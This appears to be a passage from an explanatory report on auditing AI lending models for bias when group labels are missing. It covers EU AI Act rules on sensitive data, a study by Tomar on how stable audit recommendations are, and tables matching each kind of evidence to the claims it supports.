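Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why processing the data was necessary.

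These conditions are easiest to meet with small samples of true labels, which a provider can collect for one purpose and then delete. The ban on sharing makes it harder to hand the data to an outside auditor. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI systems built by others. The EU amended the act in 2026, so a company relying on the permission should work from the amended text.

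### Rates that need a baseline

Published audit results can mislead even when the auditor has true labels. Tomar studied audits that compare several training methods and recommend one. The tests used US census survey data, four prediction tasks and five methods, including ordinary training. Tomar hid some or all of the group labels from the methods and checked whether the recommendation changed.

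The recommendation changed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons, but it also changed in 53.8% of pairs when Tomar reran audits with all the labels and a different random seed. The first figure therefore doesn't by itself show that missing labels make audits unreliable.

The two figures are not directly comparable because the reruns drew different samples of people, while each comparison with hidden labels kept the same sample. Tomar therefore concludes only that hiding labels changed recommendations less than rerunning the whole audit did. A baseline that kept the sample fixed would be lower, and some missing-label results might then exceed it.

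The study also provides little evidence about auditors who cannot see group labels. Tomar hid the labels from the methods that train and adjust models, but used all of them to measure the gaps and choose a method. A lender without labels could not choose a method this way.

When the methods had no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons. Many of these changes came from how the audit broke ties. Two of the methods need labels to have any effect, so without them they produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the audit chose among the identical models alphabetically. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

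In 94.2% of the cases where an adjustment aimed at equalized odds narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it also either widened the gap between combinations of race and sex or made the model less accurate for the worst-served combination. Most of those versions of the model had lost more accuracy than the audit's own rule allowed. Among the allowed versions, the figure was 61.7%, which Tomar could not distinguish statistically from the 55.0% found by rerunning ordinary training.

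Tomar proposes that every audit report nine things:

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | The candidate methods; the rule for choosing between them; which candidates make identical predictions |
| How large is the effect beside ordinary variation? | The same rate across reruns with full labels; how many people have labels; whether some groups lose labels more often |
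| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations of groups; accuracy for the worst-served group; which group that is and how often it changes |

These take little extra work to report, since most come from calculations the auditor has already done. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with regulators or other readers. The standard also has no item for how an auditor inferred missing labels, how often the inferred labels are wrong, or which assumption connects them to the reported gap. An audit based on proxies should disclose all three.

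### Which sentences the evidence supports

The table lists each kind of evidence with a sentence that an audit relying on it could truthfully publish. The figures come from the earlier lending examples, so they describe different lenders.

| Evidence about groups | Sentence the audit can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| True labels for everyone | "The lender approved 25% of group members and 56% of others." | Why the rates differ |
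| True labels for a random sample of 1,000 | "With 95% confidence, the approval gap is between 24 and 38 points." | Whether people who declined to answer differ from those who did |
| A proxy with known error rates | "If the proxy is as accurate here as in its test data, the gap in true positive rates is between 2 and 18 points." | Where in that range the gap lies |
| A proxy and an untested assumption | "If the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each town, the gap is 18 points. Without that assumption, it is between 10 and 30." | Whether the assumption is true |
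| No information about groups | "No group with at least a 20% share has an error rate above 20%." | The size and direction of any gap |

For the second row, suppose a lender with the same approval rates has 100,000 applicants and asks 1,000 of them whether they belong to the group, and 200 do. The last row is for a model with an overall error rate of 4% and leaves out sampling error, which matters if the auditor calculates that rate from a small sample.

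The conditions in the third and fourth rows are part of the claim. A press release that shortens the fourth sentence to "the gap is 18 points" presents an assumption about the lender's behaviour as a finding. The wider range should appear next to the estimate so that readers can judge how much the assumption contributes.

A range that includes zero also needs careful wording. An auditor who finds that a gap is between −14 and +34 points can write that the data do not show which group has the higher rate. "We found no evidence of a disparity" would also be literally true, but most readers would take it to mean that the groups fare about equally.

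Each claim in an audit should also name the groups it covers. A random sample of 1,000 people contains about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, which gives a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points when approval rates are near 50%. The auditor should say that the audit could not assess that group. Before publishing a share-weighted certificate, the auditor should also convert it into a within-group limit.

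None of this evidence shows that the model complies with the law. Where disparate-impact claims are available, a lender may be able to justify a large gap as a business necessity. A lender with no measurable gap could still have violated the amended Regulation B by treating applicants differently because of their race, if it favoured a group in one branch and disfavoured the same group in another.
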